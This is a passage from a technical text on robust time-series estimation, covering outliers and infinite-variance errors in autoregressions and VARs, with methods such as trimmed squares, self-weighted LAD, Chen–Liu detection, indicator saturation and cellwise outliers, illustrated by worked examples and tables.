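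Innovation outliers do much less harm, because each produces a large residual in only one equation at the true φ. In the series 1, 2, 1, 8, 3, 2, 2, 0.5, trimmed squares with one equation dropped removes the jump from 1 to 8 and keeps the informative step from 8 to 3 at full weight. The estimate is 0.45, the same as with the bisquare. Mallows weights would have downweighted the step from 8 to 3.

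Definitions that count only infinite estimates as breakdown miss the case where the estimate falls to zero and becomes useless. *Comprehensive definitions of breakdown points for independent and dependent observations* (Genton and Lucas, 2003) therefore proposes a definition that does not specify in advance which values are useless.

The same distinction applies to Berenguer-Rico and Nielsen's first theorem. They prove that the trimmed squares estimate stays bounded in an autoregression if fewer than one-third of the innovations are outliers, compared with one-half for independent data. The limit is lower because past outliers also enter the regressors. In an AR(1), an additive outlier counts as two outlying innovations, so one-third of the innovations corresponds to about one-sixth of the observations. A bounded estimate isn't necessarily accurate, since an estimator that always returns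 zero is also bounded. Their stronger result, equivalence to least squares on the good data, requires the number of outliers to stay below roughly √T/log T for T observations, or about two when T = 100, so the share of outliers must shrink as the sample grows.

Their simulations suggest that somewhat more outliers are tolerable. They generated pairs of cointegrated series, which wander like random walks but keep a stable relation to each other, and tested a true hypothesis about that relation at the 5% level. With 400 observations, a quick return to the relation and 20 outliers in five episodes, the least-squares test almost never rejected the hypothesis, and the trimmed-squares test rejected it 5.2% of the time. With 100 observations, a slow return and 20 consecutive outliers, the trimmed-squares test rejected it 36% of the time, slightly more often than the least-squares test.

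Berenguer-Rico and Nielsen also fitted a model of annual UK consumption and income to 67 years of data. Least squares implied that consumption closes 40% of its gap from the long-run relation each year. With the number of outliers set to four, trimmed squares excluded 2009, 2020, 2021 and 2023 and lowered the estimate to 20%. The residual standard deviation fell from 2.4% to 1.3%.

The choice of four outliers was not clear-cut. The researchers looked for the value of h that gave the smallest value of a statistic for departures from normality. This statistic was about 3 with four outliers, 117 with seven and 0.6 with eight. They searched only up to four because the method had performed well in their simulations with up to about √T/2 outliers. They note that the theory for choosing h from the data is still incomplete.

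### Trimmed squares for vector autoregressions

In a VAR, each period has a vector of k residuals, so ordering the periods by size requires a joint measure. Agulló, Croux and Van Aelst (2008), in *The multivariate least-trimmed squares estimator*, extend trimmed squares to several responses, and Croux and Joossens (2008), in *Robust Estimation of the Vector Autoregressive Model by a Least Trimmed Squares*, procedure, apply the extension to VARs. For any set H of h periods, let

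S_H = (1/h) Σ r_t r_t′

be the covariance matrix of the least-squares residuals, with the sum running over the periods in H. The estimator picks the set with the smallest determinant of S_H and uses its least-squares coefficients. With one series, the determinant is the residual variance and the method is ordinary LTS. With two, it is the product of the variances times 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the residuals. A period can therefore look extreme because its residuals have an unusual combination of signs, even if neither is large. Changing the units of a series multiplies every determinant by the same factor and leaves the choice unchanged.

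As before, the second step drops the periods whose distances r_t′ S^(−1) r_t are too large for normal residuals, then refits by least squares. Here S is the covariance matrix from the first fit, rescaled to allow for the trimming. Agulló and colleagues propose a one-step reweighting of this kind to raise efficiency.

This method discards whole periods, which wastes data when only one series has a bad value. It also lowers the share of bad values that each series can contain. Suppose five series each have 1% bad values, at different times. Then 5% of periods contain a bad value. With four lags, each of these periods can spoil five residual vectors, so together they can spoil up to 25% of all residual vectors. With 2% bad values in each series, the share can reach one half. Muler and Yohai (2013), in *Robust estimation for vector autoregressive models*, extend the BIP residuals to VARs so that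 a bad period does not disturb the residuals that follow. The cellwise trimmed squares of Raymaekers and Rousseeuw discard single entries rather than whole periods, so they waste less data.

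## Estimation when the errors have infinite variance

Least squares can estimate an autoregression even when the innovations have infinite variance. The estimates converge faster than they do with normal innovations, provided that the model is correct, the series is stationary, and the innovations are independent. However, it is difficult to work out how accurate the estimates are.

### Why large shocks speed up estimation

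Take an AR(1) with φ = 0.5 and 1,000 Cauchy innovations, for which the tail index α is 1. Half of the innovations are smaller than 1 in absolute value, but the largest is typically about 900. If it arrives in period T, then y_T is also about 900, and

y_{T+1} / y_T = φ + a_{T+1} / y_T

The next innovation is typically about 1, so this single ratio differs from φ by only about 0.001. With normal innovations, a least-squares estimate from all 1,000 observations is typically off by about 0.018. Davis and Ng (2022), in *Time Series Estimation of the Dynamic Effects of Disaster-Type Shocks*, cite an older result that, in regressions with Cauchy errors, the linear unbiased estimator with the smallest dispersion is this ratio, computed at the largest regressor and ignoring all other observations.

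The largest of n innovations grows like n^(1/α), so the estimation error can shrink like n^(−1/α), which is faster than the usual n^(−1/2) when α is below 2. Davis, Knight and Liu proved in 1992 that LAD and other M-estimators reach this rate in stationary autoregressions. Least squares is a little slower. Its error is Σ y_{t−1}a_t divided by Σ y_{t−1}². The denominator grows like n^(2/α), but the numerator contains products of two heavy-tailed variables and grows like (n log n)^(1/α), so the error shrinks like (log n / n)^(1/α). An M-estimator replaces a_t in the numerator with the bounded ψ(a_t), which removes the logarithm.

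The table shows the factor by which each convergence rate reduces the estimation error at n = 1,000. With finite variance, this factor is √n, or about 32.

| | α = 1.8 | α = 1.5 | α = 1.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, (n/log n)^(1/α) | 16 | 28 | 63 | 145 |
| LAD and other M-estimators, n^(1/α) | 46 | 100 | 316 | 1,000 |

These factors omit constants that differ between estimators, so they show how fast errors shrink but not how large they are. At α = 1.5, increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 observations divides the error by 3.5 for least squares and 4.6 for M-estimators, compared with 3.2 under finite variance. In samples of ordinary length, least squares therefore converges only modestly faster than it would under finite variance.

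M-estimators also have an advantage in autoregressions with unit roots, where shocks never fade. Sohrabi and Zarepour (2018), in *Asymptotic Theory for M-Estimates in Unstable AR(p) Processes with Infinite Variance Innovations*, study a model with a permanent cycle, in which least squares converges at rate n and M-estimators converge at rate n^(1/2 + 1/α). With 1,000 observations and α = 1.5, these rates are 1,000 and about 3,200.

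Better coefficients improve forecasts only slightly here, because the next innovation usually makes up most of the one-step forecast error.

### When the extra speed disappears

The argument holds only if the model generated the largest value. If the 900 is a recording error, the next value is unrelated to it and the ratio is close to zero instead of 0.5. One such error among the 1,000 Cauchy observations lowers the least-squares estimate from 0.5 to roughly 0.35. An error of 10 would barely change the estimate, because its square is negligible compared with those of the genuine shocks.

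If a fixed share of values contain additive errors with the same tail index as the innovations, a larger sample does not make the least-squares estimate converge to φ. The sums of the squared errors and of the squared genuine values grow at the same rate, so the estimate tends to φ multiplied by a random fraction. LAD is less affected by a single error because it weights each equation by the size of the past value rather than its square, but it still converges to the wrong coefficient if the share of errors stays fixed.

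Volatility clustering also removes the extra speed of convergence, even when every value is correct. She, Dai and Ling (2025), in *A Two-step Estimating Approach for Heavy-tailed AR Models*, note that conventional estimates can then converge more slowly than √n. In a GARCH-type model, a large value raises the next period's volatility, so a_{T+1} tends to be large when y_T is, and the ratio is no longer reliably close to φ.

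Heavy tails help least-squares estimation when they come from independent shocks, but hurt it when they come from changing volatility, because the products y_{t−1}a_t then have roughly half the tail index α of the series. If α is between 2 and 4, the sum of these products grows like n^(2/α) while the denominator grows like n, so the error shrinks like n^(2/α − 1). With α = 3.3, the earlier estimate for daily S&P 500 losses, the error falls by a factor of about 15 with 1,000 observations, instead of the usual 32. If α is below 2, the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate and the error doesn't shrink.

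### Why the usual standard errors fail

With independent innovations and α below 2, the scaled least-squares error converges to a ratio of two stable variables, multiplied by a constant that depends on φ and α. The numerator has tail index α and the denominator α/2. This limit has infinite variance, so there is no standard error to estimate. For M-estimators, the limit depends on the whole distribution of the innovations. The few equations that follow the largest shocks mainly determine these estimates, and there are too few of them to produce a normal limit.

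Software nevertheless prints a standard error, which for an AR(1) is about √((1 − φ²)/n), as with finite variance. In very large samples the actual estimation error is much smaller than this, so confidence intervals are too wide and t-tests reject too rarely. In moderate samples the heavy tails of the limiting distribution can still produce large errors.

Unit-root models are easier in this respect because a large shock raises the regressor in every later equation, which spreads the information over many equations. Sohrabi and Zarepour cite a proof that M-estimates for a random walk are asymptotically normal after suitable scaling.

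### The bootstrap and the stable likelihood

The bootstrap replaces a theoretical distribution with a simulated one. For an autoregression, it draws residuals at random with replacement, builds an artificial series from them, re-estimates the model, and repeats this many times. The usual version draws as many residuals as there are observations. This version fails when the errors have infinite variance, because the result depends on how often the largest residual is drawn. That residual is missing from 37% of the artificial series, appears once in another 37%, and appears at least twice in the rest.

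The m-out-of-n bootstrap draws m residuals for each artificial series, where m is smaller than the sample size n. With n = 1,000 and m = 100, the largest residual is absent from 90% of the artificial series, and the largest residual drawn varies among those series. Davis and Wu proved in 1997 that this works for M-estimates if m grows with n but m/n goes to zero. The theorem does not determine which m to use in a given sample.

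The forecaster must also rescale the result, because estimates from 100 observations vary more than estimates from 1,000. The correct divisor is (n/m)^(1/α), which is 4.6 at α = 1.5. Assuming α = 1.2 instead would give a divisor of 6.8 and intervals about a third too narrow. Scaling by the largest absolute value in each series, instead of by a power of n, avoids having to estimate α. Davis and Ng note that results for the heavy-tailed bootstrap cover only single series, and they treat the bootstrap intervals for their VAR as rough guides.

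Stable maximum likelihood jointly estimates φ, α and the dispersion, with the stable density computed numerically. It amounts to an M-estimator with a loss matched to the innovations. For Cauchy innovations the loss is log(1 + u²), whose derivative, 2u/(1 + u²), falls towards zero for large residuals. Andrews, Calder and Davis showed in 2009 that the estimates of α and the scale are asymptotically normal at rate √n. The autoregressive coefficients converge at rate n^(1/α), but their limit is again intractable, so inference requires a bootstrap. The method uses the data most fully if the innovations are stable and independent. Its only safeguard against additive outliers is the shape of its loss, and changing volatility violates its assumptions.

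### Self-weighted LAD

Shiqing Ling proposed a different compromise in 2005: give up the extra speed in exchange for a normal limit. Self-weighted LAD minimises

Σ w_t |y_t − μ − φ_1 y_{t−1} − … − φ_p y_{t−p}|

where μ is an intercept and the weight w_t depends only on past values. In Ling's version, the forecaster proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a threshold C, such as the 95th percentile of the absolute values of the series.
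2. For each period, add up the absolute values of those lags that exceed C. If none does, set w_t = 1. Otherwise set w_t to (C / sum)³.
3. Minimise the weighted sum of absolute residuals.

With one lag and C = 4, a past value of 8 gets a weight of 1/8. The weight multiplies the regressor in the estimating equation, so the past value enters as 1 instead of 8. A past value of 80 gets a weight of 1/8,000 and enters as 0.01. The observations just after the largest shocks produced the fast convergence, and they now have almost no influence.

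In exchange, all the averages in the large-sample theory become finite. For one lag, no intercept, and independent errors with density f(0) at zero, the variance of the estimate is approximately

E[w_t² y_{t−1}²] / (4n f(0)² E[w_t y_{t−1}²]²)

The weights keep both expectations finite, so the estimate is approximately normal and converges at rate √n whatever the value of α. This is slower than the rate without weights, n^(1/α). At α = 1.5, √n is about 32 with 1,000 observations and 100 with 10,000, while n^(1/α) is 100 and about 464.

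The weights work like the Mallows weights in GM-estimators, so they also reduce the bias from additive outliers but do not remove it.

The theory assumes a stationary autoregression and an error density that is smooth and positive around zero. The errors need only have some finite fractional moment, a condition that even the Cauchy distribution meets. She et al. describe a 2015 extension by Zhu and Ling as the only earlier estimator that had a normal limit without requiring finite moments or a model of the volatility.

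The most restrictive assumption is that the errors have a median of zero, whatever the past values were. A non-zero median only shifts the intercept if the errors are independent with a constant distribution, but it can also bias the estimate of φ if volatility changes. For example, if the error is η_t σ_t, where σ_t is the volatility and the standardised shock η_t has median 0.1, then the median of the error is 0.1σ_t, which moves with volatility. If σ_t = 1 + 0.5|y_{t−1}| and the series is mostly positive, the conditional median of y_t contains an extra 0.05 y_{t−1}, and LAD overestimates φ by about 0.05. Subtracting the median from η_t in advance does not help because, as She and colleagues explain, the data then no longer fit the original model.

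### Errors with a non-zero median

The two-step method of She and colleagues replaces the zero-median assumption with the weaker condition that the probability of a negative error, τ_0, is the same in every period. This probability can differ from one half, and the forecaster does not need to know its value.

In the first step, the program fits self-weighted quantile regressions for many trial values τ between 0 and 1. Quantile regression generalises LAD by multiplying the absolute residual by τ if the residual is positive and by 1 − τ if it is negative. At τ = 0.5 this is LAD. At τ = 0.3, negative residuals get more weight than positive ones, so the fitted line moves down until about 30% of the observations lie below it. In a model with an intercept, the estimates are biased at every τ except τ_0, as She and colleagues prove.

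The second step finds τ_0 by checking whether the signs of the residuals are predictable. A negative residual has probability τ regardless of the past when τ is correct, but the probability depends on past volatility when τ is wrong. The program therefore takes τ minus an indicator for a negative residual, multiplies it by several bounded functions of past values, and averages each product over the sample. It picks the τ that minimizes the sum of the squared averages and uses the coefficients from the quantile regression at that τ.

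The estimates of τ_0 and the coefficients are approximately normal and converge at rate √n. Their variances are complicated, so She and colleagues approximate them by random weighting. In each repetition, every equation receives an extra weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and both estimation steps are run again. The spread of the estimates over many repetitions gives the standard errors. These repetitions can also be used to test whether τ_0 is 0.5, in which case ordinary self-weighted LAD would have been adequate.

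The method works only if volatility varies. With independent, identically distributed errors, every τ gives residuals with unpredictable signs, so the data cannot identify τ_0. The lag coefficients are then the same at every τ, and only the intercept is uncertain. If volatility is nearly constant, a forecaster can therefore expect an unstable estimate of τ_0 and has little reason to prefer the method to self-weighted LAD. If the error distribution also drifts over the sample, the proof requires a finite moment of some order above one half, which excludes only extremely heavy tails.

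### A logistic likelihood for level and volatility

Self-weighted LAD leaves volatility unmodelled, but forecast intervals require it. Wang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *On a new robust method of inference for general time series models*, estimate both parts of the model

y_t = g_t + σ_t η_t

where g_t and σ_t are functions of past values with unknown parameters. They maximise the likelihood that would hold if η_t had a logistic distribution, whose tails are somewhat heavier than the normal's, although the true distribution may be different. For the level of the series, this amounts to an M-estimator with ψ(u) = tanh(u/2), a smooth relative of Huber's function that levels off at 1. If the innovations are normal and volatility is constant, the formulas of Wang and colleagues imply an efficiency of about 95% for the lag coefficients.

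Because the loss is smooth, standard errors can be computed from its first and second derivatives, without estimating the density at zero. Wang and colleagues also derive Wald and Lagrange multiplier tests, which have the usual chi-squared limits. The likelihood ratio test has such a limit only when the innovations are logistic.

The moment conditions are weaker than for the Gaussian likelihood. The estimates are consistent if η_t has a finite mean absolute value, which allows stable innovations with α above 1. Asymptotic normality, which the tests rely on, requires η_t to have finite variance, whereas the Gaussian version requires a finite fourth moment. The series itself can still have infinite variance in some models, such as the double autoregression. In that model, σ_t² contains the squares of past values, so dividing by σ_t shrinks extreme regressors much as self-weights do.

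This method requires symmetric innovations, which is stronger than requiring a zero median and rules out the skewed errors that the two-step method allows. It also scales volatility so that a normally distributed η_t must have a standard deviation of about 1.75. A forecaster who read σ_t as the standard deviation would therefore make the intervals 43% too narrow.

The influence function is only partly bounded, although Wang and colleagues list boundedness among the advantages. For the volatility parameters, a standardised shock of 10 contributes about 10 to the estimating equation, compared with 100 under the Gaussian likelihood, and the contribution keeps growing with the shock. In an autoregression with constant volatility, an additive outlier can still push the coefficient towards zero, as it does with Huber's estimator.

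### Do economic series have infinite variance?

Most financial returns seem to have finite variance, judging by the tail indices reported earlier. The main exceptions are some emerging-market exchange rates. Returns also show strong volatility clustering, so even where the variance is infinite, the fast convergence rates for independent innovations do not apply.

Davis and Ng use kurtosis to judge whether the theory of infinite variance suits macroeconomic series. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is 3 for the normal distribution and cannot exceed about n in a sample of n observations. In simulated samples of 500 observations with α = 1, the median kurtosis was 226, and only 1% of samples had a kurtosis below 38. Unemployment and industrial production have values below 10, and Davis and Ng conclude that the theory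 is inappropriate for typical macroeconomic series.

This is strong evidence against α near 1 but weaker evidence against values just below 2. For a stable distribution with α = 1.8, a rough calculation gives a typical kurtosis of 15 to 20 in 500 observations, and values below 10 would not be unusual.

The theory also concerns the innovations, which can have much heavier tails than the series. Each value of a persistent series is a sum of many past shocks, and summing brings the distribution closer to normal. In an AR(1), the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of the series is (1 − φ²)/(1 + φ²) times that of the innovations, or about a twentieth when φ = 0.95. One index of financial uncertainty that Davis and Ng study has a kurtosis of 3.4, but the kurtosis of its VAR residuals is 22. Industrial production in the same VAR has no such gap, with a kurtosis of 5.2 for the series and 4.6 for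 the residuals.

The cost of natural disasters in the United States is a better candidate for infinite variance. Davis and Ng use monthly data for 1980–2019 and add the attacks of September 2001. The series has a kurtosis of about 70 and an estimated tail index of about 1. Hurricane Katrina alone accounts for 9% of the total cost.

Davis and Ng combine such a series with ordinary ones in a VAR where one shock has infinite variance and the others have finite variance. They assume that the effect of the extreme shock on the ordinary series shrinks as the sample grows, since those series would otherwise have infinite variance too. With 1,000 observations and α = 1.5, the convergence rates imply that the estimation error falls by a factor of 100 for the effect of past disasters on the economy, 10 for the effect of the economy on disasters, and 32 for each series' dependence on its own past. The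 factor of 100 overstates the gain in precision because the coefficient itself is assumed to shrink. Relative to the coefficient's size, precision improves only at the usual rate of √n.

The pandemic raised the kurtosis of many series, but it did not show that their variance is infinite, because one event provides little evidence of how often such events occur. Suppose 720 months of normal innovations include one shock of 30 standard deviations. The kurtosis rises from 3 to about 220, within the range expected for α = 1. The Hill estimator, the usual estimator of the tail index, is based on the average logarithm of the largest values relative to a threshold. The Hill estimate from the largest 5% of the observations would fall only from about 6 to 4.2, still well above 2.

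Large shocks were informative on the condition that the series recovers from them in its usual way, and the pandemic months also fail this condition. Davis and Ng estimated a VAR for US employment and durable-goods consumption on data from 1960 to February 2020, then added the remaining ten months of 2020. The estimated responses to an employment shock changed shape completely, because least squares gave the most weight to the months that the model described worst. When Davis and Ng added the growth of covid cases as a variable, the responses returned close to their earlier form.

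## Detecting and removing outliers before estimation

Davis and Ng could add covid cases to their model because they knew which months were unusual and why. Forecasters often know neither. The main rival to robust estimation is to search the series for outliers, model or delete them, and then fit the model by ordinary methods. (Dropping the pandemic months from a VAR is a simple version in which the forecaster already knows the dates.)

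### The Chen–Liu procedure

If we knew the model's coefficients, we could find outliers with a simple regression, because each type of outlier leaves its own pattern in the residuals. In an AR(1) with coefficient φ, for example, an additive outlier of size ω changes the residual at that time by ω and the next residual by −φω. Regressing the residuals on a pattern estimates ω, and dividing the estimate by its standard error gives a test statistic.

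The earlier eight-period series with the additive outlier had φ = 0.5 and residuals of 7.5 and −5 in periods 4 and 5. The estimated size of an additive outlier in period 4 is (7.5 + 0.5 × 5)/(1 + 0.5²) = 8. If the innovations have a standard deviation of 1, the statistic is 8.9 for an additive outlier and 7.5 for an innovation outlier, so the larger statistic identifies the correct type. In the series with the innovation outlier, the residuals are 7.5 and −1, and the statistics are 7.2 and 7.5. The larger statistic again identifies the correct type, but by a small margin.

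In practice the coefficients are unknown and the outliers distort their estimates. Chen and Liu therefore alternate between detection and estimation:

1. Fit the model by maximum likelihood and compute the residuals.
2. Compute the statistic for every date and each of the four outlier types. If the largest exceeds a critical value C, subtract that outlier's estimated effect from the series and the residuals. Repeat until no statistic exceeds C.
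3. Refit the model to the adjusted series and return to step 2, until no new outliers appear.
4. Estimate the sizes of all the outliers jointly in one regression. Drop the least significant one if its statistic is below C, and repeat until all the rest pass.
5. Adjust the original series for the remaining outliers and refit the model. Return to step 4 until the residual standard deviation changes by less than, say, 0.1%.
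6. Hold these coefficients fixed and search the original series again for the final list of outliers.

Adjusting for an additive outlier means replacing the recorded value with one interpolated from its neighbours. In the short series, the first fit gives φ̂ = 0.06, but the 8 still stands out. The program replaces it with 0, and refitting gives φ̂ = 0.50.

Chen and Liu recommend using C = 3 for series of 100 to 200 observations and trying several values. They simulated AR(1) series of 100 observations with φ = 0.6 and one additive outlier of five innovation standard deviations. The average estimate of φ was 0.49 with maximum likelihood and 0.59 with their procedure. The procedure found the right date and type in 99% of the series, with about 0.3 false outliers per series. When the outlier was only three standard deviations, it succeeded in 64%. Lowering C to 2.25 raised this to 89% but produced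 four false outliers per series.

The results also depend on which types of outlier the procedure tests for. In monthly sales of US variety stores from 1967 to 1979, it found six outliers, three of them in successive months of 1976, when it tested only for additive and innovation outliers. When it tested for all four types, it found three outliers, and a single level shift of about −16% replaced the cluster in 1976.

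### Masking and swamping

Searching for one outlier at a time can fail when outliers are close together. They can prevent one another from being detected (masking) or make a good observation look like an outlier (swamping).

The table shows how additive outliers of size 2.8 in two adjacent periods change the residuals of an AR(1) with φ = 0.8 and an innovation standard deviation of 1.

| | Period T | Period T + 1 | Period T + 2 |
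|---|---|---|---|
| First outlier | 2.8 | −2.24 | 0 |
| Second outlier | 0 | 2.8 | −2.24 |
| Both | 2.8 | 0.56 | −2.24 |

If we ignore the ordinary innovations, either outlier alone would have a statistic of 3.6, above the critical value of 3. When both are present, their effects cancel in period T + 1, and the test for a single additive outlier estimates each at only 1.4, with a statistic of 1.8. The largest statistic for any date and outlier type is 2.9, so the program finds no outliers. A joint regression would estimate both at 2.8, with statistics of 3.1, but step 4 includes only outliers that the one-at-a-time search has already found.

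When a single clean value separates the two outliers, it looks like an outlier of the opposite sign, 98% as large as the real ones. A little noise can make the program flag the clean value first. After the program "corrects" it, the real outliers appear only about half their true size, so swamping has led to masking.

### The weakness of a least-squares first fit

These calculations used the true coefficients, but the procedure has to start from a fit to contaminated data, and that fit can hide even isolated outliers. In the earlier example with errors in 5% of values, least squares lowered φ from 0.8 to 0.4 and raised the residual standard deviation from 0.6 to 1.3. An additive outlier of size 3 would have a statistic of 6.4 with the true parameters but only 2.5 with the estimated ones. Using a robust scale estimate, one of the options that Chen and Liu consider, raises the statistic to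 about 4 but does not correct the error in φ̂.

Refitting doesn't always correct a poor initial fit. In simulations of a first-order moving average with θ = −0.6 (in the notation used here) and a level shift, Chen and Liu found that the estimates clustered near −0.5 when the procedure detected the shift and near +0.4 when it missed it. The shift makes neighbouring values similar, which can bias the first fit towards positive autocorrelation.

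One remedy is to start from a robust fit, as reweighted trimmed squares and the forward search do. The forward search first keeps only the observations closest to the robust fit. It then refits by least squares, adding one observation at a time, and stops when the next residual is too large for an ordinary observation. Johansen and Nielsen (2014) review the forward search alongside other methods in *Outlier detection algorithms for least squares time series regression*.

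### Indicator saturation

Another remedy is to add a dummy variable that equals 1 in one period and 0 in all others. The model then fits that period perfectly, so the other coefficients are the same as if the forecaster had dropped that period's equation. The dummy's t-statistic measures how far the observation lies from a fit to the other periods.

Including a dummy for every date at once would fit the whole sample perfectly and reveal nothing. Hendry, Johansen and Santos (2007), in *Selecting a Regression Saturated by Indicators*, therefore add them in blocks:

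1. Include dummies for the first half of the sample, so that only the second half determines the coefficients, and record the significant dummies.
2. Do the same with dummies for the second half.
3. Include all the recorded dummies together and keep those that are still significant.

This procedure can find outliers that a full-sample fit misses. Suppose a series of independent values with standard deviation 1 jumps by 10 three-quarters of the way through. The jump raises the full-sample standard deviation to 4.4, so the values after it lie only about 1.7 standard deviations from the mean. Step 2 instead estimates the mean and standard deviation from the clean first half, which puts the values after the jump about 10 standard deviations from the mean.

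The split works less well when both halves contain outliers, because they contaminate both fits. Johansen and Nielsen note that the widely used Autometrics program therefore tries many different blocks.

The main tuning choice is the gauge, the expected share of observations that the method flags when there are no outliers. Testing each dummy at the 1% level flags about one in 100 clean observations. Climate Econometrics' *Indicator saturation to detect structural breaks in time series* uses a level of 1/T for T observations, which allows for one false outlier whatever the sample size. Simulations by Nielsen and Qian suggest that a smaller gauge reduces bias in the final estimates for step indicators, which detect level shifts in the same way.

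Heavy tails raise the number of false outliers. Hendry and colleagues simulated 300 draws from a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. At a cut-off of 2.5, the method flagged 2.7% of the observations, more than twice the 1.2% expected under normality, although all of them were valid draws. Hendry and colleagues saw little sign of excess detections, which is fair only for a cut-off of 2, where the method flagged 5.2%.

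Doornik and Hendry (2016), in *Outliers and Model Selection*, argue for handling outliers and model selection jointly. Indicator saturation makes this possible because the program can choose lags and dummies in the same search. Doing both together addresses the earlier problem of outliers leading forecasters to the wrong model order.

### Why deleting the flagged dates may not be enough

Many researchers delete the outliers they detect. *Understanding the explosive trend in EU ETS prices*, a 2019 study, flagged seven dates in the returns on EU emission allowances using indicator saturation, then removed those dates from the price series and repeated the analysis.

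Yang and Sandberg show that deletion can fail even when the forecaster knows every outlier's date. Deleting a date removes the equation in which the outlier is the response but leaves the later ones in which it is a regressor. In the short series with the additive outlier, dropping only the equation for period 4 changes φ̂ from 0.06 to −0.06, while also dropping the equation for period 5 gives 0.57. A single dummy for period 4 has the same problem, so an additive outlier in an AR(p) needs p + 1 dummies. The Chen–Liu procedure avoids the problem if it identifies the outlier as additive, because it then corrects the outlying value.

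Yang and Sandberg propose also dropping the κ dates after each flagged date. In a VAR(p), setting κ = p removes the distortion completely. With moving-average terms, the distortion fades but never ends, so κ needs to grow with the logarithm of the number and size of the outliers.

They prove two main results. On clean data, dropping the extra dates does not affect the estimates in large samples. On contaminated data, the estimates converge to the same values as they would without contamination. The second result assumes that the initial screening catches every outlier, though it may also flag good observations. Their simplest conditions for both results also require the share of deleted dates to shrink to zero as the sample grows, so the theory best suits rare outliers.

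In the simulations, the estimator was given the exact dates of the outliers. The table shows the total bias over four coefficients in two-variable models with 500 observations and additive outliers of size 10. For comparison, estimating all four coefficients as zero would give a total bias of 1.03.

| Share of outliers | VAR(1), flagged dates dropped | VAR(1), next date also dropped | Moving average, flagged dates dropped | Moving average, next nine also dropped |
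|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.35 | 0.006 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.004 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.007 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

With 10% of dates flagged in clean data, the correction for the VAR, which also drops the date after each flagged one, raised the root mean squared error by only about 6%. The correction for the moving average, which drops nine more dates for each flagged one, raised it by about 40%. If the flagged dates fall at random, this second correction leaves only about 35% of the sample.

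This correction is unnecessary for innovation outliers in a VAR, and it discards useful data. In the short series with the innovation outlier, dropping only period 4 gives φ̂ = 0.45. Dropping period 5 as well removes the informative step from 8 to 3 and gives φ̂ = 0.68.

This complicates their application to the daily flow of two Icelandic rivers. For one river, the coefficient on the previous day's flow was 0.99 with the full sample, 1.21 after ordinary trimming and 1.27 after dropping the extra dates. But Yang and Sandberg observe that the flagged dates look more like innovation outliers. If so, the rise from 1.21 to 1.27 is not evidence that trimming had missed a distortion.

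They recommend using an estimator that is consistent for the outlier-free model whenever there is good reason to suspect outliers. For subsample methods, this means dropping each outlier and the dates just after it, re-estimating, and screening the residuals again until the list of outliers stops changing.

### What deletion does to standard errors

After a forecaster deletes outliers, standard software computes standard errors as if the remaining observations were the original sample. Suppose the data are clean and normal, and the forecaster fits by least squares, drops every period whose residual exceeds 1.96 standard deviations in absolute value, and refits. This removes 5% of the periods, all from the tails, so the estimated innovation variance is 24% too low. The variance of the coefficient estimates is also 22% higher than with the full sample, by a formula of Johansen and Nielsen.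 Together, these effects make the reported standard errors about 19% too small, so a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true coefficient only 89% of the time.

With a cut-off of 2.58, which removes 1% of clean observations, the standard errors are only 7% too small. The forecaster can correct them by multiplying by 1.07, or by 1.24 with the lower cut-off. These factors assume normal innovations and a single round of deletion. An M-estimator does not need this correction, because its variance formula already accounts for how the weights depend on the data.

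No simple factor can adjust standard errors for uncertainty about which outliers are real. In the moving-average simulations, the estimates form two groups, near −0.5 and +0.4, and a standard error computed for an estimate in one group would ignore the other. Deleting extreme values is also a mistake if the process itself produces them. Chen and Liu report that with some non-normal innovations, their procedure finds the extreme values but cannot distinguish outliers from a normal feature of the process.

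The main argument for dating outliers, rather than only downweighting them, is that an economist can learn from the dates. Johansen and Nielsen use one wholesaler's daily sales of whiting at the Fulton fish market in New York from December 1991 to May 1992. The three largest residuals fell on Boxing Day, Martin Luther King Day and the Wednesday before Easter. Adding dummies for these days cut the coefficient on the previous day's sales from 0.19, which was just significant, to 0.09, which was not. A forecaster can also use the holiday effect in future years, since the calendar is known in advance. Martinez and Ericsson (2025), in *Improving empirical models and forecasts with saturation-based machine learning*, apply indicator saturation to existing forecasts of US federal debt and the labour market to look for improvements.

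However, a robust fit also gives each date a weight, and the forecaster can look up the dates with the lowest weights. Dummies have the advantage of making the explanation part of the model. Because the search picked these dates for their large residuals, the dummies' t-statistics are too high, and the evidence for the explanation has to come from outside the regression. In the fish market, it comes from the holiday calendar.

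## Cellwise outliers and the work of Raymaekers and Rousseeuw

Dropping a bad date and the dates after it discards many good observations, especially in models with long lags. Jakob Raymaekers and Peter Rousseeuw, statisticians at the universities of Antwerp and Leuven, have developed methods that discard only the bad values.

Raymaekers and Rousseeuw made these methods for tables with independent rows, such as a list of cars or counties. They seem not to have designed an estimator for time series, whether called minimum dispersion or something else. They applied the methods to lagged data in only one worked example, which Agostinelli has since extended. Rousseeuw and other co-authors have also developed a method for multivariate series.

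### One bad month in many rows

To fit an AR(p) by regression, a program builds a table in which each row holds one value of the series and the p values before it. Traditional robust methods treat each row as either entirely good or entirely bad. The cellwise model, which Alqallaf and colleagues published in 2009, instead starts from a clean table and replaces single cells with arbitrary values. If each cell is bad with probability ε, independently of the others, a row of d cells contains at least one bad cell with probability

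1 − (1 − ε)^d

In *Challenges of cellwise outliers*, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2023) recall that speakers at seminars in Zurich presented this formula in the early 1980s as part of an open problem.

In a table of lags, one bad month appears in p + 1 rows. But the cells within each row are all different observations, so the formula still gives the expected share of affected rows.

| Model | Cells per row | Bad cells | Rows affected |
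|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 2 | 5% | 10% |
| AR(4) | 5 | 5% | 23% |
| AR(12) | 13 | 5% | 49% |
| Five-variable VAR(4) | 25 | 1% | 22% |
| Five-variable VAR(12) | 65 | 1% | 48% |

Methods that discard rows need a majority of the rows to be clean, so with twelve lags they are close to their limit. More than half the rows are contaminated when 5.2% of months are bad in the AR(12), or when 1.1% of cells are bad in the VAR(12). Discarding a VAR(12) row because of one bad cell also discards 64 good ones.

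### Wrapping

One way to keep the good cells is to estimate the covariance matrix of the table's columns robustly and compute the coefficients from it:

β̂ = Σ_xx^(−1) Σ_xy

Here Σ_xx contains the covariances among the lags, and Σ_xy those between the lags and the current value. With the ordinary covariance matrix, this formula gives the least-squares estimate.

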